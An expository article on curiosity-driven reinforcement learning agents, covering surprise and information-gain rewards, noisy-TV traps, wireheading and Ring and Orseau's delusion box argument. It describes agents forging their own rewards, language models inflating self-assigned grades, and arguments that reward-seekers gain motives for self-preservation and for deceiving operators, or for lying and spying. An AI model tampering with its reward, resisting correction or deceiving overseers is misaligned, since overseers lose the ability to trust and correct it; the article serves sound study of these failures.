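# Delusion boxes and self-generated surprise in curiosity-driven agents

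## Curiosity rewards and three ways to cheat them

A curiosity-driven agent is a computer program that earns reward for learning about its surroundings. It is trained by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward and an observation, such as a camera image or a video game screen. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase total reward. The agent has access to the state of the world only through its observations.

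Usually the designer supplies the reward from outside: points in a game, or +1 for reaching an exit. This works badly when rewards are rare. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the examples of a maze that pays only at the exit and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before anything counts as success. An agent that starts out acting at random may never stumble on the reward, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience and not from success at the outside task. The two add up to

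$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i},$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the outside (extrinsic) reward at step $t$, $r_t^{i}$ is the intrinsic one, and $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts.

Adding a curiosity reward can make the difference between success and total failure. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in a nine-room maze that gave a reward of +1 only in the room furthest from the start. With this outside reward alone, the agent never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They also removed the outside reward and still got respectable play in many video games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, losing resets the wall to a pattern the agent has seen many times and predicts well. A half-demolished wall keeps producing new patterns, so the agent learns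 to keep the ball in play even though it never sees the score.

### Four quantities to reward

"Curiosity" can refer to several quantities, which differ greatly once the agent can influence what it observes. In this section, $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed so far, $a$ is its next action, $o$ is the resulting observation, and $p(o \mid h,a)$ is the probability the agent's model assigned to $o$ beforehand.

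The simplest candidate is correct prediction. The agent names the observation it thinks most likely, $\hat{o}$, and earns

$$r = 1 \ \text{ if } \hat{o} = o, \quad r = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is an odd sort of curiosity, since the agent gets the most reward in a perfectly predictable world. It belongs here because Ring and Orseau made it the goal of one of the four agents they used to study self-deception in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

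Surprise, or surprisal, turns this round and pays for the unexpected:

$$r = -\log_2 p(o \mid h,a).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of surprise is the bit. An observation with probability one half carries 1 bit, one with probability one quarter carries 2, and one the agent was certain of carries none. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* explains that entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Agents that work from images rarely compute an explicit probability. Burda and colleagues use the squared distance between the predicted and actual observations, or between compressed versions of them, which amounts to surprisal if the model's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width. Most "surprise-seeking" agents in experiments seek this kind of prediction error.

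Learning progress pays for getting better at prediction. If $e$ is the prediction error, then

$$r = e_{\text{before}}(o) - e_{\text{after}}(o),$$

with the two errors measured before and after the model trains on the new observation. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace both this reward and the reward for raw error to papers that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. A close relative is compression progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe it as the saving in the total number of bits needed to write down the model plus the data given the model, so that a bloated model counts against the agent.

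Information gain needs an agent with explicit beliefs. The agent holds a set of hypotheses $H$ about how the world works, gives each a probability $P(H)$, and updates these by Bayes' rule when it observes $o$. Its reward is the distance its beliefs have moved:

$$r = \sum_H P(H \mid o)\, \log_2 \frac{P(H \mid o)}{P(H)}.$$

This expression is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs (the prior) to the new ones (the posterior). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead defines information gain as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. The two definitions agree when averaged over the observations the agent expects. They can differ on a single observation, because the divergence is never negative, but the entropy difference is negative when an unexpected result leaves the agent less sure than before.

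The term "surprise" can be confusing because Itti and Baldi's *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* uses it for information gain, the change in beliefs, rather than for surprisal. The two quantities behave in opposite ways when the world is random.

### A television with eight channels

Suppose the agent's world contains a television with a button that switches it to one of eight channels. All eight are equally likely on every press, whatever was showing before, and the agent observes only the channel number. The agent has already pressed the button often enough to know the odds.

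Its model now gives each channel probability 1/8, so every press yields $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits of surprise, even the ten-thousandth. Learning progress is zero because the model's forecast is already the best possible. Information gain is also zero because the agent was already certain that the channels are equally likely, and no channel number is evidence against that. An agent rewarded for correct predictions would avoid the button, because only one guess in eight is right, for an average reward of 0.125 per press, while watching the same channel without pressing earns 1 at every step.

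A second television has a button that steps through the eight channels in a fixed order and then repeats it. The agent knows this but has no idea which of the 40,320 possible orders the manufacturer chose. The first press again yields 3 bits of surprise. The second yields about 2.8, because only seven channels remain. The eighth yields nothing, since only one channel is left, and the television is predictable from then on. The surprise totals 15.3 bits, all of which is also information gain, because each press eliminates every order that does not fit.

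On the first press, an agent rewarded for surprise gets the same 3 bits from either television. The bits from the fixed-order set come from ignorance that experience can remove, which machine-learning researchers call *epistemic* uncertainty. The random set produces noise, or *aleatoric* uncertainty, which no amount of learning removes. Researchers use the term "noisy TV" for a source of endless unpredictable observations that they place in an agent's environment to see whether it distracts the agent.

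A single observation can contain some of each. Say the agent gives even odds to two hypotheses: the button picks a channel at random, or the button is broken and always gives channel 1. It presses and gets channel 5. The probability of that was $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac18 = \tfrac1{16}$, which makes 4 bits of surprise. The identity that separates the parts appears in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*:

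$$-\log_2 p(o) = \text{information gain} + \text{remaining uncertainty}.$$

The remaining uncertainty is the surprisal the observation would have had under the hypotheses the agent now believes. Seeing channel 5 rules out the broken button, so the probability of the random button doubles from one half to one, a gain of 1 bit. The other 3 bits are noise. The next press gives the agent another 3 bits of noise and no gain.

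*Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) retells Itti and Baldi's illustration of the same split, which uses television static. When static first fills the screen, the viewer's beliefs shift a good deal, because something has evidently broken. If the static persists, the viewer's beliefs stop changing, but the exact pattern of black and white dots remains as unpredictable as ever, so surprisal stays high even though the static is boring.

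For real agents, the line between noise and ignorance depends on the learner. A computer usually produces "random" numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random to anyone without the computing power to reverse it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses such generators to argue that a measure of information has to account for the observer's computational limits. If such a generator controlled the television, an ideal learner would eventually learn to predict its output, but an ordinary neural network never would. Burda and colleagues add that a weak learning algorithm, too simple a model or a partial view of the world can trap an agent in the same way as true randomness.

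The other complication is that the zero reward for learning progress on noise assumes a learner that has finished learning, whereas neural networks keep adjusting. If a network moves its prediction one hundredth of the way towards whatever it has just observed, its error on that observation falls by one hundredth, and a reward that compares the errors on that observation before and after the update records some progress. The next press pulls the prediction somewhere else. The agent has received a small reward without learning anything about future presses, so a reward for learning progress can be immune to noise in theory and still reward it slightly in practice. Bhaskara and Wang expect the improvement to be smaller on noise than on learnable events, and they regard the error after one update as a poor estimate of the noise that will remain in the end.

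### Wireheading and its counterpart in curiosity

Wireheading means raising a reward signal by interfering with how it is produced, instead of doing what it was meant to reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the simplest form, in which the agent changes the code or output of the computer program that calculates its reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents wireheading as a function that maps the true reward to the reward the agent receives. If the agent rigs its sensor to report 1, the function returns 1 whatever the true reward is.

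Curiosity makes interference easier because the agent calculates an intrinsic reward from its observations. It can change those observations without touching the reward program. If the reward is surprise, the agent doesn't need to falsify anything, since genuine randomness is just as rewarding. A curious agent therefore does the equivalent of wireheading when it collects curiosity reward from events under its control that teach it nothing about the world it was supposed to explore.

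Whether all of this counts as wireheading depends partly on the definition. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) distinguishes tampering with the reward channel, which includes changing the data the reward function reads, from "farming", which means repeating a rewarded loop in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again to collect the pickup reward. Under this distinction, an agent that feeds itself false observations is wireheading, while one that keeps pressing the television's button is farming, because the surprise is real and accurately measured. The fault in the television case is the designer's choice of what to measure.

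The division matters because the remedies differ. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal. Sealing the sensors would not solve the television problem, though, because that requires the designer to change the reward.

Metoyer's own experiments tested tampering with an intrinsic reward, though not a pure curiosity reward. The agents had three internal "needs" that built up over time, and were rewarded for relieving them. In a small grid world, where the task was to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, agents succeeded in 71 of 80 training runs. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs, they succeeded in 2 of 80. Yet on every layout Metoyer checked, the policy with the highest total reward used the reset once or twice and then went on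 to the goal. Trained agents can therefore tamper with their reward more or less than an analysis of the optimal policy would suggest.

### Three acts

A curious agent can manufacture its own reward in three ways, which require very different abilities. A reward that prevents one may still allow another.

The most direct is to alter its own observations. Ring and Orseau model this with what they call a delusion box, which is any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Behind the box lies the inner environment, the part of the world that produces the unaltered observations. If the inner environment sends out $o_t^{e}$, the agent receives

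$$o_t = d(a_t, o_t^{e}),$$

where the agent's action $a_t$ includes the program $d$ that the box will run. At the start $d$ passes everything through unchanged. In a physical robot the box might be a picture taped over the camera lens, or write access to the memory where the video frames arrive.

To do this, the agent needs an action that can alter the path between the world and its own input. It loses its view of the world, at least while the box is running and for whatever part of the observation the box overwrites. Ring and Orseau point out that an agent with an ordinary outside reward loses less, because it can forge only the number that carries the reward and still receive everything else. An agent whose reward depends on the observations themselves has to replace those, and so can no longer see the world. The forgery also has to suit the reward. A constant blank screen is ideal for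 an agent rewarded for correct predictions but worthless for one rewarded for surprise, because the second agent must produce something it cannot itself predict. It needs a source of randomness, since it could predict a film it had composed frame by frame.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses "self-delusion" for an unrelated fault in sequence models, which are systems trained to continue a sequence of text or actions. After picking one of two boxes at random, such a model may treat its own choice as evidence and predict with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked. This inference error disappears if the model treats its actions as interventions in the world. It doesn't involve tampering with sensors or trying to raise a reward.

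The second act is to trigger a random source that already exists, as with the button on the eight-channel television. The agent can do this with an ordinary action and no special access, provided it tries the action often enough to discover the reward. Its observations remain true, and it can leave at any time. It does lose time, and an agent rewarded for surprise tends to lose more as it goes on. An unexplored room might yield 20 bits on the first visit and almost nothing on the fifth, while the button yields 3 bits on every press. If the number of rooms is limited, the button eventually becomes the more rewarding choice.

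Hou and colleagues separate noise that is present anyway, like a television already switched on, from action-triggered noise, which appears only when the agent does something. Some defences work against the first kind but fail against the second. One popular method compares observations using only features that help identify which action the agent took. A screen flickering by itself contains no information about the agent's actions, so in principle the method ignores it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that giving the agent a remote control was enough to defeat this method. Burda and colleagues introduced the remote control when they added a television to their maze to see whether it would hold the agent up.

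The third act is to build a new source of surprise. The agent might assemble a machine that tosses coins, or write a program that draws random shapes on a screen. This is much harder than pressing a button. The agent must be able to make lasting changes to its surroundings, and it must either predict the reward from the finished device or build it by luck, because the machine tosses no coins until it is complete. The environment must also contain the parts. The agent in Burda and colleagues' maze could only move forward, turn, stand still and change the channel, so it could not build anything. Construction uses time and materials, and afterwards the agent suffers the same loss as one that presses a button. Its observations are still accurate, but they are of something it made itself.

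An agent that builds its own television, rather than finding one, can also choose the kind of unpredictability that suits its reward. If the reward is learning progress, pure noise is a poor choice. A fixed-order television that shuffles its channels every hour works better, because the agent's model has to relearn the order after each shuffle. The model shows real improvement each time, so the agent can keep collecting reward without ever learning anything useful. If the reward is information gain, the result depends on the agent's hypotheses. If each possible order is a hypothesis, every shuffle restores 15.3 bits of uncertainty for the agent to remove. If the hypothesis is "a television that shuffles at random", the agent settled that question long ago, so each new order is only noise and earns no reward.

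## The delusion box argument: which of four agents would deceive themselves

The delusion box comes from a thought experiment in a 2011 paper by Ring and Orseau. They imagined giving each of four idealised agents, all with different aims, a box that could rewrite its observations, and worked out which agents would use it. They concluded that agents seeking reward, a goal or correct predictions would deceive themselves, while an agent seeking knowledge would not. AGI-11's *Prizes* lists this paper and a companion as winners of the theory prize at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

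### The box and the planner

At each step the agent sends out an action with two parts,

$$a_t = \langle d_t,\, a_t^{e} \rangle,$$

where $d_t$ is a program for the box and $a_t^{e}$ is an act on the inner environment, such as moving an arm. The inner environment responds with $o_t^{e}$, and the agent receives $o_t = d(a_t, o_t^{e})$, as before.

The program might ignore its input and return a blank screen, or change one number and copy the rest. Ring and Orseau assume for simplicity that the inner environment cannot read the program, so nothing in the world reacts to the self-deception. The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts. It has to learn from experience that some of them change only what it sees.

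The agent chooses its actions with a planner modelled on AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes AIXI as keeping a mixture of all computable environments, updating it on new data, and planning by "expectimax", which averages over what the world might do and maximises over what the agent might do. Ring and Orseau accept that no computer could run such an agent, because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy. That guarantee makes it useful for studying the limits of agents that computers can run.

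Each of the agent's hypotheses is a program $q$ that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations. The agent starts by giving each program a weight $\rho(q)$. In AIXI the weight is $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with 1/1024 and a 20-bit program with about one millionth. The programs contain no randomness, and a single wrong observation therefore eliminates a program for good. The total weight of the programs that still fit the history $h$ is

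$$\rho(h) = \sum_{q \text{ fits } h} \rho(q).$$

This total can fall or stay the same, but it never rises. The planner itself takes three lines:

$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a}\, v_t(ha)$$

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\, u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

The agent picks the action with the highest value. To value an action, it considers every observation that could follow and weights the value of each resulting history by the observation's probability. That probability is the share of the surviving programs' total weight that belongs to programs that print the observation. The value of a history is its utility $u(h)$ multiplied by a horizon weight $w(t, |h|)$, plus the value of the best next action, where $t$ is the present step and $|h|$ is the length of the history. The horizon weight sets how much utility counts at each distance into the future.

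Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, points out that the reasoning about the box applies to any way of assigning probabilities to histories, not just AIXI's.

### Four aims

The agents share this planner and differ only in $u$ and $w$.

| Agent | Utility $u(h)$ | Horizon weight $w(t,k)$ for a future step $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | 1 up to $m$ steps ahead, then 0 |
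| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | $2^{t-k}$, which halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | 1 up to $m$ steps ahead, then 0 |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | 1 at exactly $m$ steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation. The goal-seeking agent has a goal that it can reach only once and that depends only on its observations. For example, its goal can be that its camera shows an open door, but not that the door is actually open.

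The knowledge-seeking agent's utility rises as it eliminates hypotheses. The minus sign puts this utility outside the 0 to 1 range that Ring and Orseau set for all utilities, but adding 1 would fix this without changing any decision. On the television that steps through eight channels in an unknown fixed order, all 40,320 orders are equally likely at first. One press leaves 1/8 of the weight, two leave 1/56, and eight leave 1/40,320. The negative logarithm of 1/40,320 is 15.3 bits, the same total as for surprise and for information gain. These three quantities coincide when no hypothesis includes randomness, so the 2011 knowledge-seeker is then in effect a surprise-seeker. Because its horizon weight picks out one distant step, the agent's choices depend on how much it will know by then, not on how early it finds out.

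Ring and Orseau also define an "optimal" version of each agent, which already knows the true environment. They replace $\rho$ with the true environment in the second line of the planner and keep it everywhere else. The optimal knowledge-seeker therefore foresees exactly what each action will reveal, but scores itself by how much an agent without that knowledge would have learned. Ring and Orseau expect each learning agent to end up behaving like its optimal version, though they don't prove this.

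### Forged rewards and forged goals

Statement 1 is that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. Let $P(DB)$ be the probability it gives to living in a world with a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects in such a world without using the box. If it programs the box to report a reward of 1, and the box exists, it gets 1 at every step. Its expected reward per step is therefore at least

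$$v(\text{yes}) = P(DB) \cdot 1.$$

If the agent leaves the box alone, it gets $\bar r$ in worlds that have one. In worlds without one, Ring and Orseau allow it the best conceivable reward, which is 1. Its expected reward is therefore at most

$$v(\text{no}) = P(DB)\,\bar r + \bigl(1 - P(DB)\bigr) = 1 - P(DB)(1 - \bar r).$$

The agent must use the box once the first number exceeds the second. Collecting the terms in $P(DB)$ gives $P(DB)(2 - \bar r) > 1$, or

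$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

With an average honest reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. At a probability of 0.6, the box guarantees 0.6, but honest work could still bring up to 0.7. At 0.7, the box guarantees more than honest work could bring, 0.7 against at most 0.65. An agent that gets no reward from honest work switches by the time it thinks there is a 50% chance of a box. One that averages 0.9 may not switch until it is 91% sure. As long as the average honest reward is less than 1, the threshold is below certainty, so enough evidence will always make the agent switch.

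The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches. It will probably switch sooner, because both bounds favor honest work. They assume that a failed forgery attempt yields nothing and that honest work yields the maximum wherever there is no box. If honest work yields 0.5 in both kinds of world, the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.5.

The agent must first believe in the box, so Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to make $P(DB)$ as high as the argument needs. Once it believes, better reasoning doesn't help. They note that even a Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile, would offer no protection. It could prove that using the box is worthwhile, because the box does raise the agent's utility as the designer defined it.

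A wiki entry on the forum LessWrong credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with arguing, before the delusion box was proposed, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives a more recent version without the uncertainty. It assumes that one action, forging the reward, yields 1 in every state, while honest actions yield at most $r_{\text{task}} < 1$. Forging then beats honest work by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, however much the agent values future rewards.

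The same researchers tested the idea by training two small language models on a reward equal to the grade each model gave its own answer. When the task was to summarise news articles in one sentence, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The incentive accounts for only part of this gap, because self-grades on that task exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. The other model inflated its grades on arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75. One would expect this when an action consists of an answer and a grade, since the model can inflate the grade without changing the answer. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker could likewise forge its reward and continue to act on the world, but it would no longer have any reason to do the task.

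Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who has written several responses to the argument, sees this agent as the exact counterpart of the wireheaded rat. In the original experiment, which James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain. The other three agents have no reward signal to stimulate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard describes the box as a natural way to extend the idea to them, but not a precise analogy.

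Statement 2 is that the goal-seeking agent will use the box too. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal, and let $l$ be the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal honestly. Since each step of delay halves the utility, forging the string is worth at least $P(DB)\cdot 2^{-n}$ and honest work at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore forges no later than when

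$$P(DB) > 2^{\,n-l}.$$

Suppose the goal is to see a picture of a mountain summit, which the agent can do in one step by forging a frame or in ten steps by climbing. The threshold is $2^{-9}$, so a probability of 0.2% is enough to make forgery worthwhile. If the climb takes only two steps, the threshold is one half. If the goal is instead to see a plant grow through a hundred consecutive frames, forging them also takes a hundred steps, so the threshold rises to 1 and the agent gains nothing by cheating.

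The goal-seeking agent has to replace whatever part of its view the goal depends on, but only until the goal is complete. After that, no action earns any more utility, so all its actions are tied. Ring and Orseau's planner breaks ties by taking the first action in a fixed order, which could be any action.

### The prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker

Statement 3 is that the prediction-seeking agent will use the box, and the argument rests on counting the agent's mistakes. Suppose each observation is either 0 or 1. The agent predicts the digit that carries more of the remaining weight, so each mistake eliminates at least half of that weight. The remaining weight cannot fall below that of the true program $q$, which is never wrong. The agent therefore makes at most about $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes. If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the agent could make up to 1,000 mistakes.

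Learning only that the world contains a box takes fewer mistakes than identifying the true environment. The set $Q_B$ of all environments with a box includes the true environment $q_b$ and many others, so it has more weight than $q_b$ alone. If $Q_B$ starts with a sixteenth of the total weight, the same count gives four mistakes instead of a thousand. Once environments with a box make up more than half of the surviving weight, the agent programs the box to show something predictable, such as a blank screen, and scores 1 at every step.

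The prediction-seeker blinds itself because it has to predict the whole observation, and it might wrongly predict anything it lets through from a complicated world. The goal-seeker also blinds itself. Ring and Orseau think this resembles human drug use more closely than the reward-seeker's behaviour does, since the reward-seeker keeps its reason and its view of the world.

The argument is loose in places. Four is a rough figure, not a guarantee, because a mistake can eliminate worlds with a box as well as worlds without one. The box also helps only by preventing future mistakes. In a world without randomness, the agent eventually makes its last mistake, and from then on it earns the same 1 per step from honest observation as from the blank screen. In a complicated world, though, the mistakes still to come may fill the agent's whole horizon.

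A prediction-seeker might not even need a delusion box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau observes that an agent trying to predict every possible future could jump into a trap, where it would see the same thing whatever it did and its predictions would be perfect.

Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". To see why, suppose there are sixteen equally likely hypotheses, of which four describe worlds with a box and twelve describe worlds without one. The agent sends out a program for a blank screen, and the screen goes blank. The twelve worlds without a box would have shown something else, so the agent rules them out and $\rho(h)$ falls from 1 to 1/4. Using the box once was worthwhile because the agent learned that the box exists.

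The agent learns nothing from writing a second program. The four surviving worlds differ only in their inner environments, which the box is hiding, so the agent would see the same output in all four. Whatever it writes, $\rho(h)$ stays at 1/4. If it switches the box off and observes the inner environment, it can tell the four worlds apart and bring $\rho(h)$ down to 1/16. Ring and Orseau make the same argument in general terms. A program for the box cannot push $\rho(h)$ below $\rho(Q_B)$, the total weight of the worlds with a box, but observing the inner environment can push it towards $\rho(q_b)$, which is smaller.

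Orseau explains in the interview that a knowledge-seeking agent cannot introduce new knowledge into the world because it already knows what it would be introducing, so knowledge, unlike reward, is not easy to fake in this way. Orseau suspects, without being sure, that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial aim with this property. Orseau also likes that a knowledge-seeking agent only has to explore, whereas most agents must divide their time between exploring and exploiting what they have already found.

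### How far Statement 4 reaches

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because many of them fall short of theorems and proofs. Hibbard agrees that the arguments for Statements 1 to 3 use formal notation but are not complete proofs. The argument for Statement 4 is weaker still. Statements 1 to 3 are about agents that learn, whereas Statement 4 is about the optimal version, which already knows its environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, and by the end of their discussion they assert that it will. Orseau later published a proof of convergence for a more developed form of the agent, which, according to the interview, works only in environments without randomness.

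The word "consistently" also allows for some use of the box. The example with sixteen worlds shows that a knowledge-seeker has a reason to try the box at least once, and Ring and Orseau set no limit on how often the agent may return to it. Their argument against the box depends on the agent having more to learn from the inner environment. The argument weakens once the agent has learned nearly everything there, because it then gains almost nothing by looking.

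The most serious gap concerns randomness. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) restates the result on the conditions that the box programs cannot produce all observations at random with equal probability and that the agent cannot predict the environment. Even then, Hibbard writes only that a knowledge-seeker "may" choose the environment over the box.

In Ring and Orseau's model the randomness condition holds automatically, because a box program is a function whose output is determined by its input. If the box contained a coin, the argument would fail. The agent's hypotheses are all deterministic, so they would need a separate program for each possible sequence of tosses. Every toss would then eliminate about half of those programs, and ten tosses would cut $\rho(h)$ roughly a thousandfold. The agent would count this as learning and could continue forever. In *Universal knowledge-seeking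 agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced a new agent meant to fix this inability to tell noise from knowledge.

A real agent might not need a coin to surprise itself. Ring and Orseau's agent has unlimited computing power, so it can work out in advance what any program it writes will print. An agent running on an ordinary computer could send the box a good pseudorandom generator and fail to predict the output, even though it wrote the program. Orseau's intuition that the agent already knows what it would introduce doesn't hold for such an agent.

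Statement 4 also covers only one of the three ways a curious agent can manufacture its reward, which is altering its own observations. It does not protect against a source of surprise in the inner environment. Suppose the world contains a button that reads out a list of a million arbitrary digits, one per press. The knowledge-seeker would value every digit, since each one eliminates the hypotheses with a different digit in that place. Ring and Orseau describe the agent with AIXI's weights as maximising the Kolmogorov complexity of its knowledge, meaning the length of the shortest program that could produce it, so a list with no pattern is ideal. Within the model this is real knowledge and not self-deception, because the list is a fixed fact about the world, but it may still disappoint a designer who wanted the agent to explore.

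### When the world can rewrite the agent

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau make the agents mortal by putting each agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and change it.

The idea grew out of the companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), in which Orseau and Ring let agents modify their own code in an environment that could read the code but not write to it. They tested the agents with what they called the Simpleton Gambit. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains it as an offer of an extremely high reward in exchange for losing the ability to do anything afterwards except a default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts because no other action offers as much reward. If it is mistaken about the offer, it ends up with a very low reward and no way to recover.

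Once the environment can also write to the agent's code, the agent's action gains a third part, a description of its intended program for the next step. Each observation now includes the agent's actual program. For comparison, Ring and Orseau introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 when its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

Statement 5 is that the survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. For example, action 1 might be safe while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries action 0 again, so it will not find out if action 0 later becomes harmless or even useful. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption behind Statement 1 that the agent has explored enough to be confident about the box.

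Statement 6 is that the optimal reward-seeker is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for it in a special case where the agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and always sets the box to output 0. The original programs the box to report a reward of 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so once the reward-seeker has secured its reward, it can lose it only by losing its original program. The two agents have the same utility at every step and the same horizon, so they make the same choices.

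The equivalence is exact only in this special case, but Ring and Orseau believe that real reward-seekers with access to a delusion box could behave the same way under reasonable circumstances. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without the formalism. It argues that the mere prospect of tampering with its reward would give an AI system a strong goal of self-preservation. The system would also have an incentive to deceive, since things could go badly for it if its human operators noticed.

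The reward-seeker can easily deceive itself and still survive because it can still see the world. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice. It must also keep its code intact, since the simpleton in its version of the example passes the world's observations straight through, which would cause a long run of prediction errors. But it has to watch the world to avoid danger, and watching also causes errors. The goal-seeker faces a similar conflict. Ring and Orseau suggest that it might first look for a safe place to use the box, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, or it might pursue the goal without the box if that looked less dangerous.

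Statement 7 is that the knowledge-seeker cannot be reduced to a survival agent. Ring and Orseau argue for this using a different agent, which they call "surprise-seeking" and which gets a utility of 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. To be equivalent to the survival agent, it would have to earn 1 exactly when its code is intact. If an agent with altered code receives only predictable zeros, then only an intact agent can be surprised, but an intact agent may still go many steps without any surprise. The surprise-seeking agent therefore has to explore the world as well as survive.

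Ring and Orseau also claim that the surprise-seeking agent, like the knowledge-seeker, cannot use the delusion box to maximise its utility. They offer no separate argument for this, but it holds in their setting, because the count of mistakes used for Statement 3 shows that no fixed program can surprise an ideal predictor indefinitely. The claim does not carry over to the surprise-seeking neural networks of later experiments. For any predictor that a computer can run, another program can compute its forecast and output something else. A delusion box containing that program would surprise the predictor endlessly, as would one that output random coin flips.

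Statement 7 still leaves the knowledge-seeker a reason to survive, since it must keep its code intact to go on making intelligent choices. Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it somewhat more timid. They still conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that acts as designed.

Hibbard disagrees that this is enough. The knowledge-seeker escapes the box through a very specialised choice of utility and horizon, which is little help to someone who wants an agent to do anything other than learn. It could also still take what Hibbard calls unintended instrumental actions, which an agent takes because they serve its aim, not because anyone asked for them. Hibbard's examples include lying to people, manipulating them and spying on them. An agent that aims only to find things out would already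 have enough reason to spy.

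## Knowledge-seeking agents in worlds that contain noise

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, designed the knowledge-seeking agent as an alternative to AIXI, which needs a teacher to define its rewards and can behave suboptimally. Orseau's agent needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world completely. For a class of horizon functions, Orseau proved that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that the value of its behaviour converges to the value of the best possible exploration. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state that this result holds for deterministic computable environments, where the history and the action determine the next observation. If the world contains a coin, the agent may spend all its time tossing it.

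### One probability for ignorance and noise

From here on, the agent's hypotheses may contain randomness. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gives every possible observation $o$ a probability $\nu(o)$, and the agent gives each hypothesis a weight $w_\nu$, its current probability that $\nu$ is true. Leaving the history and the action out of the notation, the agent's overall prediction is the average

$$\xi(o) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(o).$$

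Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe two versions of the 2011 agent, with the utilities

$$u_{\text{Square}} = -\xi(o), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}} = -\log \xi(o).$$

Each utility is named after its expected value. For the Square utility this is $-\sum_o \xi(o)^2$, a negative sum of squares, and for the Shannon utility it is Shannon entropy. The Shannon utility itself is surprisal. Ring and Orseau's $-\rho(h)$ is the Square utility applied to a whole history instead of a single observation.

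Both agents prefer improbable observations, but the Square agent's utility can never exceed 0, while the Shannon agent's has no upper limit. The Square agent gets −0.5 for the result of a fair coin toss, −0.001 for a one-in-a-thousand event and −0.000001 for a one-in-a-million event, so it hardly distinguishes the last two. For the same events, the Shannon agent gets 1, about 10 and about 20 bits.

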